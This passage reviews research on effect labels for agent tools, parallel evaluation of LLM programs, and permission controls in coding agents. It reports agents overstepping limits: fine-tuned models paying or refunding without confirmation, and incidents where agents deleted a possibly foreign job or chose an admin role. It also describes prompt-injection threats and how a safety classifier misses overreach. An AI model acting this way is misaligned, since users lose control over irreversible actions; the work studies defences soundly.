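Kovalenko and Redchych used EffectWorld to train small open models, mainly the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. They fine-tuned it on 20,975 example conversations, of which 5,976 showed correct solutions to EffectWorld office tasks and the rest came from public collections. They then tested it on 498 office tasks of the same kinds, 775 harder ones with unfamiliar requests and irrelevant tools, and 547 tasks in a shop whose 17 tools had not appeared in training. A task counted as a success only if the agent reached the goal, reported the right facts, changed nothing else and left an effect-safe trace.

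In the first version of the training, the model saw each tool's name, description and parameters but not its labels. For a second version, Kovalenko and Redchych wrote the effect and the idempotence flag into each description, in the style of MCP annotations. They also gave the office tools different names in a third of the EffectWorld conversations, so that the model could not simply memorise which names call for confirmation. The results below are for the mode in which the model may issue several dependent calls in one turn:

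| | Original model | Trained, labels hidden | Trained, labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on familiar office tasks | 52.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Success on harder office tasks | 51.7% | 81.5% | 81.2% |
| Success on unseen shopping tasks | 74.4% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop | 7 | 24 | 19 |

Even in the shop, the trained model succeeded more often than the original and wrote about a third as many tokens. But it also made more payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation, 24 in 547 tasks compared with the original model's 7. On tasks that involved buying an item, the success rate fell from 75% to 32%, largely because the trained model often paid without asking. On familiar office tools, training eliminated the problem. The original model made 94 unconfirmed deletions and other destructive calls on the basic office tasks, and the first trained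 model made none.

Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model had learned to ask for confirmation based on the names of the office tools, not their effects. With the labels, unconfirmed calls fell from 24 to 19, but a difference of this size could be chance. The share of purchases that followed a confirmation rose from 32% to 50%. They suspect that renaming the tools in a third of the conversations was too little. They added the labels and the new names together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. They also did not show the labels to the original model without further training, although most agents that use MCP tools work this way.

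Three other small models also made more unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop after training. The counts rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6, and from 2 to 39. These comparisons are weaker because none of the three models succeeded on more than 14% of the shopping tasks before training. Some may have made few unconfirmed purchases because they rarely got as far as a purchase. All the models are far smaller than those behind leading commercial agents, and the larger models may make better use of labels.

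A different training method, contrasting good and bad turns, cut the unconfirmed calls to 5. But success in the shop fell to 67.1%, compared with 83.7% for a version with the same amount of additional training on good examples only.

The original model's results partly support De Goes. The model seldom paid without asking, although it had no labels, only tool names and descriptions and a general instruction to confirm irreversible actions. A label that calls a tool for placing orders destructive may add little for a reader who already understands what the tool does.

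### Labels for the model and labels for the runtime

In these experiments, the model read the labels as part of the tool's description, so they affected its behaviour only as far as its training allowed. A runtime can instead enforce a label by checking it before executing each call. If the runtime had held every destructive call in the shop until the user confirmed it, none of the 24 unconfirmed calls would have gone through, whatever names the model had learned. A prompt injection may cause the model to request a call, but it cannot change a label that the runtime stores where the model cannot modify it.

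A label's accuracy matters more when a runtime enforces it. A model given a tool called `delete_file` with a read-only label may detect the contradiction, but a runtime that checks only the label will allow the call. Hungerford and colleagues distinguish hints, which are useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, whose value depends on their being true. They want to put contracts in the runtime or in the systems that grant access, rather than in the annotations.

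The operator of a runtime can write its labels. Trofimov and Novikov examined six systems for running agents more safely and found that their protection depends on such declarations, for example lists of which calls are reversible. Kovalenko and Redchych think labeling takes little work, since each tool needs one effect, one flag and one footprint pattern. That is probably right for an office assistant with 18 tools. But an operator who lets users connect any of the 98,291 tools in the census cannot label them all by hand, so De Goes's complaint about the effort involved applies again.

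The operator can make sure that some labels are true. If a tool runs on the operator's own computer without network access, it cannot contact an outside service, whatever its author declared. If it runs on somebody else's server, the operator has to limit what that server can reach, for example by giving a mail tool an access key that permits reading but not sending.

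## Running pure code early and external calls together

Programs that call language models spend most of their running time waiting for external calls. For their work on PopPy, Mell and colleagues timed 35 such programs, and in every one the internal code took well under 1% of the total. One program that searches for arithmetic expressions spent 0.028 seconds out of about 269 on internal code. Speeding up the internal code would save almost no time, but running it earlier can save a lot because it determines when each external call can start.

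The invoice program wastes time because it sends the model the question about the second mail only after receiving the answer about the first, although the second question doesn't depend on that answer. A programmer can fix this by hand with threads or with Python's `async` and `await`, but few do. Mell and colleagues cite figures of 22% for data scientists and less than 1% for Python files on GitHub. Concurrent code is also hard to test and prone to bugs.

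Opportunistic evaluation needs no such changes to the program. The runtime evaluates internal code out of order so that every external call starts as soon as its arguments are available. Pure code allows this because nobody outside the program can tell when an addition or comparison took place. *Opportunistically Parallel Lambda Calculus* (Mell, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the strategy and the scripting language Opal. Quasar and PopPy build on this work.

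### Quasar's rewrite rules

Quasar's interpreter runs a program by rewriting it in steps, each of which replaces one piece with something closer to a result. Mell and colleagues divide the rewrite rules into internal and external ones. An internal rule might replace a variable with its value, select a branch of a conditional once its condition is True or False, or unroll a loop into one copy of its body for each item in the list.

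The only external rule replaces a finished external call in the program with its result.

Before that, the interpreter has to start the call. A call is dispatchable when all its arguments are values, such as numbers or text. After each rewrite, the interpreter looks for dispatchable calls it has not started, runs each in a separate thread and adds it to a set of pending calls. Each entry in the set pairs a call with an empty slot. When the call finishes, its thread writes the result into the slot, and the external rule can apply. Meanwhile, the interpreter keeps applying internal rules wherever it can. The program has finished when no rule applies and no call is pending.

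The value of `total` in the invoice program can change during a run, so a runtime that executes lines out of order might read the wrong value. In Quasar, a variable keeps its first value. The compiler therefore gives each new value of `total` its own name and turns the loop into a fold, an operation that passes a running value from one iteration to the next.

### The invoice program in three rounds

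At the start, the interpreter can dispatch only `list_mails`, because its one argument, the number 4, is already known. The interpreter cannot unroll the loop until it has the list, and it cannot start `send_mail` until it has the total, which is part of the mail's text.

When the four mails arrive, the interpreter unrolls the loop. Written in Python's syntax, with `Q` for the question to the model, the program now looks like this:

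```python
a1 = ask_model(Q, mail1)
total1 = 0 + parse_amount(mail1) if a1 == "yes" else 0
a2 = ask_model(Q, mail2)
total2 = total1 + parse_amount(mail2) if a2 == "yes" else total1
a3 = ask_model(Q, mail3)
total3 = total2 + parse_amount(mail3) if a3 == "yes" else total2
a4 = ask_model(Q, mail4)
total4 = total3 + parse_amount(mail4) if a4 == "yes" else total3
send_mail("accounts", "Unpaid invoices: " + str(total4))
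```

Each total depends on the one before it, but the questions depend only on the mails. All four queries are therefore dispatchable, and the interpreter starts them together. Suppose the model answers yes, no, yes and no, and the two invoices are for 120 and 80 euros. The internal rules then reduce `total4` to 200, and `send_mail` becomes dispatchable. If a query takes three seconds and the other calls take one second each, the run looks like this:

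| Round | Starts after | Pending calls | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | `list_mails` | 1 s |
| 2 | 1 s | `ask_model`, four times | 3 s |
| 3 | 4 s | `send_mail` | 1 s |

The program finishes after 5 seconds. Python makes the six calls one after another and takes 1 + 4 · 3 + 1 = 14 seconds. For n mails, Python takes 3n + 2 seconds, while the opportunistic run still takes 5, provided the model service accepts n requests at once. If some queries are slower than others, the second round lasts as long as the slowest query.

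The four answers may arrive in any order. If the fourth comes first, the interpreter can check whether `a4` equals "yes" and look for the amount in that mail before `total3` is available. This assumes that `parse_amount` uses only Quasar's subset of Python. If it relied on a Python library, it would be an external call, and the program would have one more round, which would take almost no time.

No scheduler could send the mail earlier, because its text depends on all four answers. Apart from the interpreter's overhead, a program under opportunistic evaluation takes as long as its slowest chain of calls in which each call depends on the previous result. In the invoice program, that chain is the listing, one query and the mail. A program that calls a model for a draft, then for a critique of the draft, then for a revision based on the critique is a single chain, so opportunistic evaluation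 doesn't speed it up.

The interpreter also has to evaluate a condition and select a branch before it can start any call in that branch. Under Quasar's ordinary rules, it therefore never starts the model call in `if customer_agreed: ask_model(question, mail)` before evaluating `customer_agreed`.

Mell and colleagues show that opportunistic evaluation makes the same external calls as sequential evaluation in programs that finish. Programs that never finish can behave differently. If an endless loop comes before `send_mail("accounts", "Done")`, Python never sends the mail. A runtime that makes each call as soon as its arguments are available will send it, because the arguments don't depend on the loop.

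### Why the order of evaluation does not change the result

Out-of-order evaluation is acceptable only if the order doesn't affect the result, a property called confluence. Mell, Kallas and colleagues proved that the small formal language underneath Opal is confluent if each external call returns the same result in every run. The condition is needed because a model may return "yes" in one run and "no" in the next.

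To fix the results, they needed a way to identify the same call in two runs that proceed in different orders. They label every statement, at first with its position in the program. When the interpreter replaces statement 3 with the body of a function, it labels the new statements (3, 1), (3, 2) and so on. The query about the second mail therefore has the same label whether its answer arrives first or last.

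Apart from one rule that renames variables, each step replaces a single statement and leaves the others alone. If a program p allows two different steps, at labels ℓ1 and ℓ2, taking one of them leaves the other available, and both orders lead to the same program:

```
if      p → p1  at ℓ1     and     p → p2  at ℓ2
then    p1 → p12  at ℓ2   and     p2 → p12  at ℓ1    for some p12
```

Repeated swaps of this kind can turn one order of evaluation into another without changing where it ends.

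The proof assumes that an external call's behaviour depends only on its arguments. This is reasonable for a query to a model service without memory, but wrong for a calendar. A search for events doesn't use any value that an earlier `update_event` returns, so a runtime that orders calls only by their arguments would start both at once, even though the update can change the search results.

### Order-sensitive calls in ordinary Python

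Opal solves this problem by turning the hidden dependency into a value. Printing takes the output stream as an argument and returns a new version of it, which the next print needs:

```python
stdout1 = print(stdout0, "first line")
stdout2 = print(stdout1, "second line")
```

The second print must now wait for the first, under the same rule that makes `send_mail` wait for the total. Opal programmers request this ordering by writing `&stdout` in each call.

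PopPy applies the idea to ordinary Python without such marks. A developer puts a decorator, a one-line marker, above each function that belongs to the internal code. The compiler then links every external call to the one before it, as if all of them had to run in order. Annotations on the external functions relax this order:

| Annotation | What the call waits for besides its own arguments | Example |
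|---|---|---|
| `sequential` | All earlier sequential and read-only calls | Printing a line |
| `readonly` | All earlier sequential calls | Comparing two lists that other code may change |
| `unordered` | Nothing | Querying a model |

PopPy treats a function without an annotation as sequential, so a missing annotation can slow the program down but cannot change what it does. If nobody annotates `ask_model`, the invoice program takes 14 seconds, as it does in Python. A wrong annotation is more serious. If someone marks `send_mail` as unordered, a program that sends two mails may send the second one first.

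PopPy's three annotations are coarser than footprints and their conflict rule. Updates to events 17 and 23 would both be sequential in PopPy, so one would wait for the other. Mell and colleagues say their design could support finer distinctions later.

In many places, the compiler cannot determine what a line of Python will do. For example, if `values` is a list, `values += new` changes the list in place, which affects any other code that uses it, so the operation has to stay in order. If `values` is a tuple, a sequence that cannot change, the same line creates a new tuple and the order doesn't matter. The type of `values` can depend on what the program assigns to it while running. Keeping all such operations in order would be safe but would lose nearly all the parallelism.

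PopPy therefore postpones the decision. When the interpreter reaches an external call, it queues the call and starts a controller, a lightweight thread that identifies the actual function and arguments. The controller finds the matching annotation and waits for the earlier calls that the annotation specifies. PopPy includes annotations for Python's operators, for 336 methods of data types whose values cannot change, and for common calls such as model queries and web requests.

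The arithmetic search program shows how these parts work together. It skips expressions it has already scored and logs a line for each candidate. Given the candidates a, a, b and b, PopPy starts the query for the first a and adds a to the set of seen expressions without waiting for the score. It then skips the second a as a duplicate and starts the query for b. The two queries run at the same time, while PopPy holds the four log lines so that it can write them in order. If a programmer ran the four iterations in parallel instead, both iterations for a might check the set before either had added a to it, and the program would then send the same query twice.

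Error handling is the main feature PopPy leaves out. Internal code can raise an error but cannot catch one, because the possibility of an error would make it uncertain which line runs next. If an external call fails, PopPy stops the whole program and reports the error. By then, calls from further down the program may already have run. For example, if a program queries a model and then sends an email with fixed text, the email may go out before the query fails. Python would have stopped at the query without sending the email.

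### Starting calls together and merging them

In the second round of the invoice program, four requests run at the same time. Merging would replace them with one request that covers all four mails. Concurrency and merging often appear together, but concurrency reduces waiting time, whereas merging reduces the number of requests and the work that comes with each one.

Haxl, a Haskell library for fetching data from databases and web services, was an early system that merged requests automatically. Facebook's announcement, *open sourcing haxl a library for haskell*, lists merging separately from fetching data from several sources at once and from caching. *There is No Fork* (Marlow, Brandy and colleagues, 2014) explains how Haxl finds requests to merge without explicit concurrency instructions from the programmer. Two fetches joined by a certain Haskell operator cannot use each other's results,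 so the library can collect both before it contacts the data source.

The Hackage page for Haxl's first release, *haxl 0.1.0.0*, describes a common database performance problem. A program fetches a list of n customers and then sends a separate query for each customer's orders, making n + 1 queries in total. Haxl can combine those n order queries into one without any change visible to the programmer.

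Merging requires a service that accepts several items in one request and returns a separate answer for each. Databases do this well. The optimiser in EffectWorld could also merge calls because the simulated office had batch versions of some tools. A language model accepts any text, so a runtime could put all four mails into one prompt, but the answers might differ from those to four separate prompts. The model could confuse two mails, and a prompt injection in one mail could alter the answers about the other three. A runtime can therefore merge database lookups automatically, but the programmer should decide whether to merge model queries.

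Opal, PopPy and Quasar leave the set of external calls as the programmer wrote it. Quasar, however, combines requests for the user's permission so that the user can approve several calls at once.

### Changing the handler instead of the script

Effect handlers can produce similar gains in standard Python, without a special interpreter. Wang (2025), in *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts*, starts from a script that asks a model for topics in a research area, requests a description of each topic and logs it. `get_topics`, `get_description` and `log` are abstract operations, and the programmer runs the script inside a set of handlers for them:

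```python
with AsyncHandler(), AsyncLLMHandler(), AsyncSeqHandler(), AsyncResearchTopicsHandler():
    research_topics()
```

The script took about 20 seconds with handlers that wait for every answer, at two seconds per query. Wang estimates it would take about 5 seconds if the queries ran in parallel. Only the handlers change between the two versions, and other handlers can return recorded answers for a test.

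In the parallel version, the handler for `get_description` sends the request and immediately returns a future, a placeholder for the answer. The loop can then go on to the next topic. `log` accepts a future and prints the text when it arrives. Another handler, `AsyncSeqHandler`, makes each print wait for a signal from the previous one, so the lines appear in their original order.

With many effect handlers, a program stops at each operation until the handler resumes it, so it cannot reach the next one. Returning a future gets around this limitation. *Parallel Algebraic Effect Handlers* (Xie, Maclaurin and colleagues, 2021) points out that existing designs often force effects to run in sequence because of this stopping, and proposes handlers for loops with parallel iterations. In one example, each iteration may add to a shared total but cannot read it until the loop has ended, so the runtime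 can do the additions in parallel and combine the results at the end. Footprints treat two additions to the same counter as a conflict, and a label for add-only operations would avoid this.

Futures also limit which scripts can run unchanged. Wang's example only passes the descriptions to `log`, but the invoice program compares each answer with "yes". If `ask_model` returned a future, the program would compare a future with a string. Python treats the two as unequal and raises no error, so the accounts department would get an email saying that the unpaid invoices total 0. The handler could wait for each answer before returning, but then the program would take 14 seconds again. To get the right total in 5 seconds, the programmer would have to rewrite the loop to start all four queries before looking at any answers. Quasar programs need no such rewrite, because the interpreter postpones each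 comparison until both values are available.

Python also doesn't force a script to use the abstract operations. A script can open a file or contact a server directly, and no handler will intercept the call. The version of `parse_amount` that writes to `amounts.log` would run under Wang's handlers without anyone noticing the write. Using the abstract operations is a convention, which may be enough for code written by a cooperative programmer but doesn't protect against a model that has followed a prompt injection.

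In Quasar, `open` can only be an external call, so the interpreter would add it to the pending set. But Quasar's external functions are ordinary Python, which the interpreter cannot inspect. If someone supplied all of `parse_amount` as an external function, the pending set would show the call to `parse_amount` but not the file it writes.

### How much time the systems save

Mell and colleagues tested Quasar on programs that GPT-5 wrote to answer questions about everyday photographs from the GQA dataset and to complete the office-style tasks in AgentDojo. The GQA programs call other models, such as one that finds objects in a picture. To compare Quasar with Python fairly, the researchers recorded the result and duration of every external call and replayed the recording for both versions of each program.

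The evaluation also included 80 tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark in which each question comes with about 100 documents, most of them irrelevant. In these tasks, the program holds the documents in variables and passes selected ones to a smaller model, GPT-5-nano.

| Tasks | Average cut in running time | Tasks with calls that could run in parallel | Average cut on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
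| GQA | 18% | 49% | 37% |
| AgentDojo | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 93% | not reported | not reported |

On the first two sets, most programs gained nothing because each call had to wait for the one before. The gain is far larger on BrowseComp-Plus because a program can send many documents to the smaller model at once. A 93% cut means the program runs in about a fourteenth of the time. If 38% of AgentDojo tasks became 54% faster and the others stayed the same, the average would be about 21%. The reported average is higher, so some of the others presumably became faster too.

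The averages cover only programs that compiled and ran in Quasar, and for GQA and AgentDojo they exclude programs that took 0.1 seconds or less in Python. They also exclude the time GPT-5 spent writing each program, so someone waiting for an agent's answer would see a smaller relative gain. Replayed calls always take their recorded time, even if a real service would slow down when many requests arrived together.

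PopPy's evaluation used live queries to GPT-5.6-luna and took the median of ten runs. The arithmetic search program took 271 seconds in Python and 40 seconds in PopPy, a speed-up of 6.7 times. The geometric mean speed-up was 1.8 times across all 35 programs and 3.9 times for the five written by people, which implies roughly 1.6 times for the 30 written by models. Many of the model-written programs are short and handle a single request, so they have fewer calls to run in parallel.

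Mell and colleagues also compared PopPy with LangGraph and six other frameworks in which developers describe an agent as a graph of steps. On the five human-written programs, PopPy was on average 2.0 to 3.2 times as fast as these frameworks, mostly because the frameworks cannot run the iterations of a general loop in parallel. PopPy was 17.2% slower than versions the researchers had parallelised by hand.

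PopPy achieves this even though it slows internal code by a factor of 17 to 300 in the five human-written programs. In the arithmetic search program, the time spent only on internal code rose from 0.028 to 2.3 seconds, which is small compared with the four minutes saved. In a program that does heavy computation in its own Python code, the slowdown would outweigh the time saved.

Opal, PopPy and Wang's handlers have all been tried on Tree-of-Thoughts, a method in which a model proposes partial solutions to a puzzle, scores them and continues from the best. Opal was 6.2 times as fast as the implementation published by the method's inventors. PopPy's arithmetic search program uses the same method. Wang measured three puzzles in which the player has to reach 24 with four given numbers:

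| Numbers | One call at a time | Parallel handlers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 10, 13 | 412.57 s | 36.93 s | 11.17 times |
| 2, 10, 10, 13 | 458.03 s | 34.16 s | 13.41 times |
| 5, 6, 8, 13 | 464.54 s | 35.01 s | 13.27 times |

Wang states an average of 10.88 in the text, but this is lower than any of the three rows, so the rows are the better guide. These figures do not show that Wang's handlers are faster than Opal or PopPy, because the three tests used different models and settings, and the speed-up depends heavily on how many partial solutions the search keeps. When Mell and colleagues raised that number from 1 to 20 in PopPy, the speed-up grew from 2.39 to 9.80 times.

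Comparisons with hand-written parallel code are a better test of the systems themselves. Opal's running time was between 1.3% and 18.5% longer than that of hand-optimised programs in Rust, a language known for speed. Opal can also use part of an answer before the rest arrives. In one script, a model lists cities in Oceania and then suggests excursions in each. Opal prints the first city's name and requests excursions there as soon as the name arrives, while the model is still writing the list. The total time fell from 51 to 9.2 seconds, and the wait for the first line of output fell from 7.4 to 1.3 seconds.

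### The cost of a restricted language

Mell and colleagues have models write Python because models have never seen Quasar code and struggle to write it directly. But a model may still use a feature outside the permitted subset. The tests with GPT-5 therefore also recorded how often the programs ran without an error:

| | GQA: ran | GQA: correct | AgentDojo: ran | AgentDojo: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
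| Unrestricted Python | 99.6% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 64.5% |
| Quasar, instructions only | 97.9% | 71.4% | 82.8% | 63.4% |
| Quasar, with compiler messages | 99.5% | 72.3% | 89.2% | 67.7% |

On GQA, the restriction lowered the share of programs that ran by less than two percentage points. On AgentDojo, more programs ran in Quasar than in Python, but the gap was only six tasks.

Quasar's compiler checks a program before any of it runs, so the model can use the compiler's messages to correct a rejected program before it causes any effects. A model can also learn from the error message when a Python program fails halfway, but by then the program may already have sent an email or deleted a file. Each extra attempt takes time because it needs another query to the model that writes the code.

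Smaller models had more trouble with the subset. Only 92% of GPT-4.1-nano's GQA programs ran, and 65% were correct. After Mell and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 900 programs written by GPT-5, 99% of its programs for 100 other tasks ran and 71% were correct, close to GPT-5's figures.

The separation also lets Quasar track how uncertain a result is. Model queries return sets of plausible answers, and modified internal rules carry these sets through the program to a final set. Mell and colleagues adjusted the size of the sets so that the final one would miss the right answer in at most about 10% of tasks. On average, it missed in 7.9% of GQA tasks and 8.6% of AgentDojo tasks. However, the final set did not narrow to a single answer in 58% of GQA tasks and 84% of AgentDojo tasks, so users would often learn only that the result was uncertain.

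## Asking for permission when a program reaches an effect

Since internal code has no effects, a runtime can let it run freely and check only the external calls. It compares each call's label and arguments with the user's policy, then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user:

```python
def external_call(tool, args):
    decision = policy(label[tool], args)     # "allow", "refuse" or "ask"
    if decision == "ask":
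        decision = ask_user(tool, args)      # "allow" or "refuse"
    if decision == "refuse":
        raise PermissionError(tool)
    return tool(*args)
```

If the policy requires permission only for outgoing mail, the invoice program stops once, before `send_mail`. If the policy also requires permission for model queries, the program stops five times. Without labels, the runtime has to request permission for all six calls.

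Like the labels, the check must run outside the model, where a prompt injection cannot change it. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, that the software enforces permission rules, while instructions in a prompt affect only what the model tries to do. The version for developers who build their own agents first checks rules that forbid calls, so no later setting can override them. It then checks the session's general permission mode, followed by rules that allow particular calls. Only a call that none of these settles goes to the developer's own code, which can ask a person.

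### Permission modes in coding agents

A permission mode is a ready-made policy for a whole session. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six for Claude Code. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar choices for its coding agent, Codex. The user combines a sandbox mode, which limits what a command can do, with an approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask for permission.

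| What the agent may do without asking the user | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | Manual | `read-only` |
| Explore and write a plan, but edit nothing | `plan` | `read-only` |
| Edit files in the project | `acceptEdits` | `workspace-write`, which also allows routine commands |
| Take other actions if a second model approves them | `auto` | `workspace-write` with Auto-review |
| Make only calls approved in advance, with all others refused | `dontAsk` | `read-only` with approvals set to `never` |
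| Nearly everything | `bypassPermissions` | `danger-full-access` with approvals set to `never` |

The rows match only roughly. For example, `acceptEdits` covers file edits and a few file commands such as moving and copying, while OpenAI lets Codex run routine local commands inside the workspace. The operating system enforces Codex's sandbox, which by default stops commands from using the network or writing outside the workspace. Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, but the user turns it on separately from the permission mode.

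In Claude Code's plan mode, the user normally has to approve a written plan before the agent may edit anything. The user can then review each edit or let the agent continue in auto mode. A user who picks auto mode has approved a description of the work and may never see the individual calls.

Codex also uses the MCP annotations. A tool always needs approval if its own annotations mark it as destructive, even if they also mark it as read-only. This rule doesn't detect false annotations.

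### How often people refuse

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. These figures don't prove that people approve without reading, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But many users also avoid the prompts. By August, 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode.

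The August post also reports a direct test of attention. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts, a drop researchers call approval fatigue.

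Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so adding their judgement would have made little difference. These results come from a company explaining why it changed its product's default. The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and people may be more careful on their own projects.

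Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with two automatic checks. The first scans tool results for prompt injections and, if it finds one, adds a warning to the text that the agent reads. The second is a classifier, a separate model that reviews an action before it runs. Calls to tools that cannot change anything skip the classifier, and so do edits inside the project, which users can inspect and undo through version control. A call's effect therefore still determines whether it needs review, but the classifier now decides whether to allow shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, instead of the user.

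The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict and errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower stage, which reasons before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tool results so that the agent's justifications and text planted on a web page can't influence the verdict.

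On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls auto mode an improvement over skipping permissions altogether, but arguably a step back for someone who reviews every action carefully.

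Data from real use also favours auto mode, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Asking about several calls at once

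Quasar keeps the user in charge of every external call but combines the questions. Mell and colleagues use the same separation that lets calls run in parallel. Since internal code needs no permission, the interpreter can run it as far as possible and collect every call it reaches. In simplified notation, with P for the program and E for the calls in progress, the algorithm is:

```
run_batched_approval(P):
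    E = {}
    while P has dispatchable calls:
        S = all dispatchable calls in P
        ask the user to approve S
        if the user refuses: stop the program
        start every call in S and add it to E
        P = run_internal(P, E)
    return P

run_internal(P, E):
    repeat:
        if a call in E has finished:
            put its result into P and remove it from E
        else if an internal rule applies to P:
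            apply it
        else if E is empty:
            return P
```

The first function begins each round by finding the calls whose arguments are all known. It shows them to the user in one prompt, and a refusal ends the run. If the user approves, the function starts all the calls and passes control to the second function.

`run_internal` puts each result into the program as it arrives and applies the internal rules. When it can do neither, it waits for the calls still in progress. It returns only when no call is pending and no internal step is left, so the next prompt contains every call that the program can reach without further permission. This delays some prompts, because the user doesn't see a call that becomes ready early until the slowest call of the previous round finishes.

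On the invoice program, the algorithm asks three times:

| Prompt | Calls | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `list_mails` | Reading the latest four mails |
| 2 | `ask_model`, four times | Sending the question and each of the four mails to the model |
| 3 | `send_mail` | Sending "Unpaid invoices: 200" to the accounts department |

Python would stop at each of the six calls. For n mails, batching replaces n + 2 prompts with three.

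Mell and colleagues measured the saving on the three benchmarks they also used for running time. They compared the number of interactions needed to approve every external call in Python and in Quasar:

| Tasks | Average reduction in prompts (± standard deviation) | Tasks where batching was possible | Average reduction on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 26% ± 29 | 50% | 53% ± 17 |
| AgentDojo | 26% ± 26 | 57% | 44% ± 19 |
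| BrowseComp-Plus | 97% ± 1 | not reported | not reported |

The standard deviations on the first two sets are about as large as the averages because roughly half the programs gained nothing. On BrowseComp-Plus, a 97% reduction means about one prompt instead of 33.

The baseline requires permission for every external call, which makes these savings look more useful than they are. On GQA and BrowseComp-Plus, most of the saving presumably comes from model queries, and a policy that allowed these automatically would remove their permission prompts without any batching. In the invoice program, batching reduces the number of permission prompts from six to three, while the policy that requires permission only for outgoing mail reduces it to one.

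### Whether fewer prompts make an agent safer

Mell and colleagues present batching as a way to improve security, but they measured only how often the program interrupts the user. They did not run a user study, so their evaluation cannot show whether people refuse dangerous calls more often when they see them in batches.

Anthropic's figures give some reason to expect that batching permission requests would help. Testers were less likely to refuse the dangerous command after many prompts, so users might stay more attentive if a program asks less often. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people think harder about larger decisions. But this may not apply to batches, because a plan is written for a person to read, while a batch is a list of calls with arguments. Users may also reject a plan simply because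 they want the work done differently.

The list can also become very long. If the invoice program went through 400 mails, Quasar would still ask three times, but the second prompt would contain 400 calls. A user who skimmed it could approve one harmful call along with 399 routine ones. Asking 400 separate questions would probably be little safer, since only 5% of testers still refused the dangerous command after 50 prompts. A better interface might group similar calls and put unusual ones at the top, but nobody has tested this with Quasar.

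In Quasar, the user also cannot approve 399 calls and reject one, because refusing a batch ends the whole run. By then, earlier batches have already taken effect. Suppose a program moves a meeting and then emails the participants the room that the calendar has assigned. The email needs the result of the move, so it comes in a second batch. If the user refuses the email because its wording is wrong, the program stops after moving the meeting but before telling the participants.

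When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes holding reversible changes in a buffer, where the runtime can commit them or roll them back, so that only irreversible calls need a decision beforehand. The runtime could roll back an uncommitted change to a local file, but not a sent email, a payment or a deletion on somebody else's server.

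### A permitted kind of call and a wanted call

The user wants a particular call, but a label such as {send mail} describes a kind of call, and covers an email to a stranger as well as one to the accounts department. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists this problem among the threats to agents under its traditional name, the confused deputy, in which a program uses a legitimate power for a purpose or a person it was not meant to serve.

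An agent can exceed what the user authorized even without an attacker. In an incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. The user had clearly asked for a deletion, so a policy based only on the kind of call would have allowed it. In another case, an agent had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control.

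Permission prompts therefore have to show the arguments, and policies have to be able to test them. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows network access to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. A mail policy could similarly allow messages to the accounts department and require approval for every other recipient. Metere describes rules of this kind, which test both the capability and its arguments, and keeps them in a file the model cannot reach.

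Rules work well for recipients because someone can list the acceptable ones in advance, but less well for amounts, since nobody knows the right total before the program has read the mails. In the invoice program, the code fixes the recipient before any mail arrives, so a prompt injection in a mail cannot redirect the message. But a fraudulent mail could contain a false demand for 9,000 euros, and if the model answers "yes", the total for the accounts department will be too high. The last permission prompt would read "Unpaid invoices: 9200". A user who expected about 200 might notice, but a user who had no idea what to expect would need to see which mails the total came from.

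### Planning to avoid prompts

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of approvals by tracking where data comes from. Their method, called information-flow control, labels data and attaches policies to tools. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. Data derived from several inputs is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people who may read all the inputs may read the result. For example, if Ana and Ben may read one email, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

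The context in which the agent decides to make a call has a label too. With ⊑ for "is at most as restricted as", a call complies with the policy if

```
label(context)  ⊑  limit(tool)    and    label(argument i)  ⊑  limit(tool, i)   for every i
```

Kolluri and colleagues use two policies. A consequential action must come from a decision made in a trusted context. A call that sends data out must either come from such a decision or send the data only to people allowed to read it. The runtime asks the user for permission only when a call violates one of these policies.

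Most external text is untrusted, so an agent that reads it directly soon needs approval for every consequential action. An earlier system called FIDES therefore puts untrusted results into variables whose contents the planning model doesn't see. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. If it opens the variable, its context becomes untrusted, and later actions need approval.

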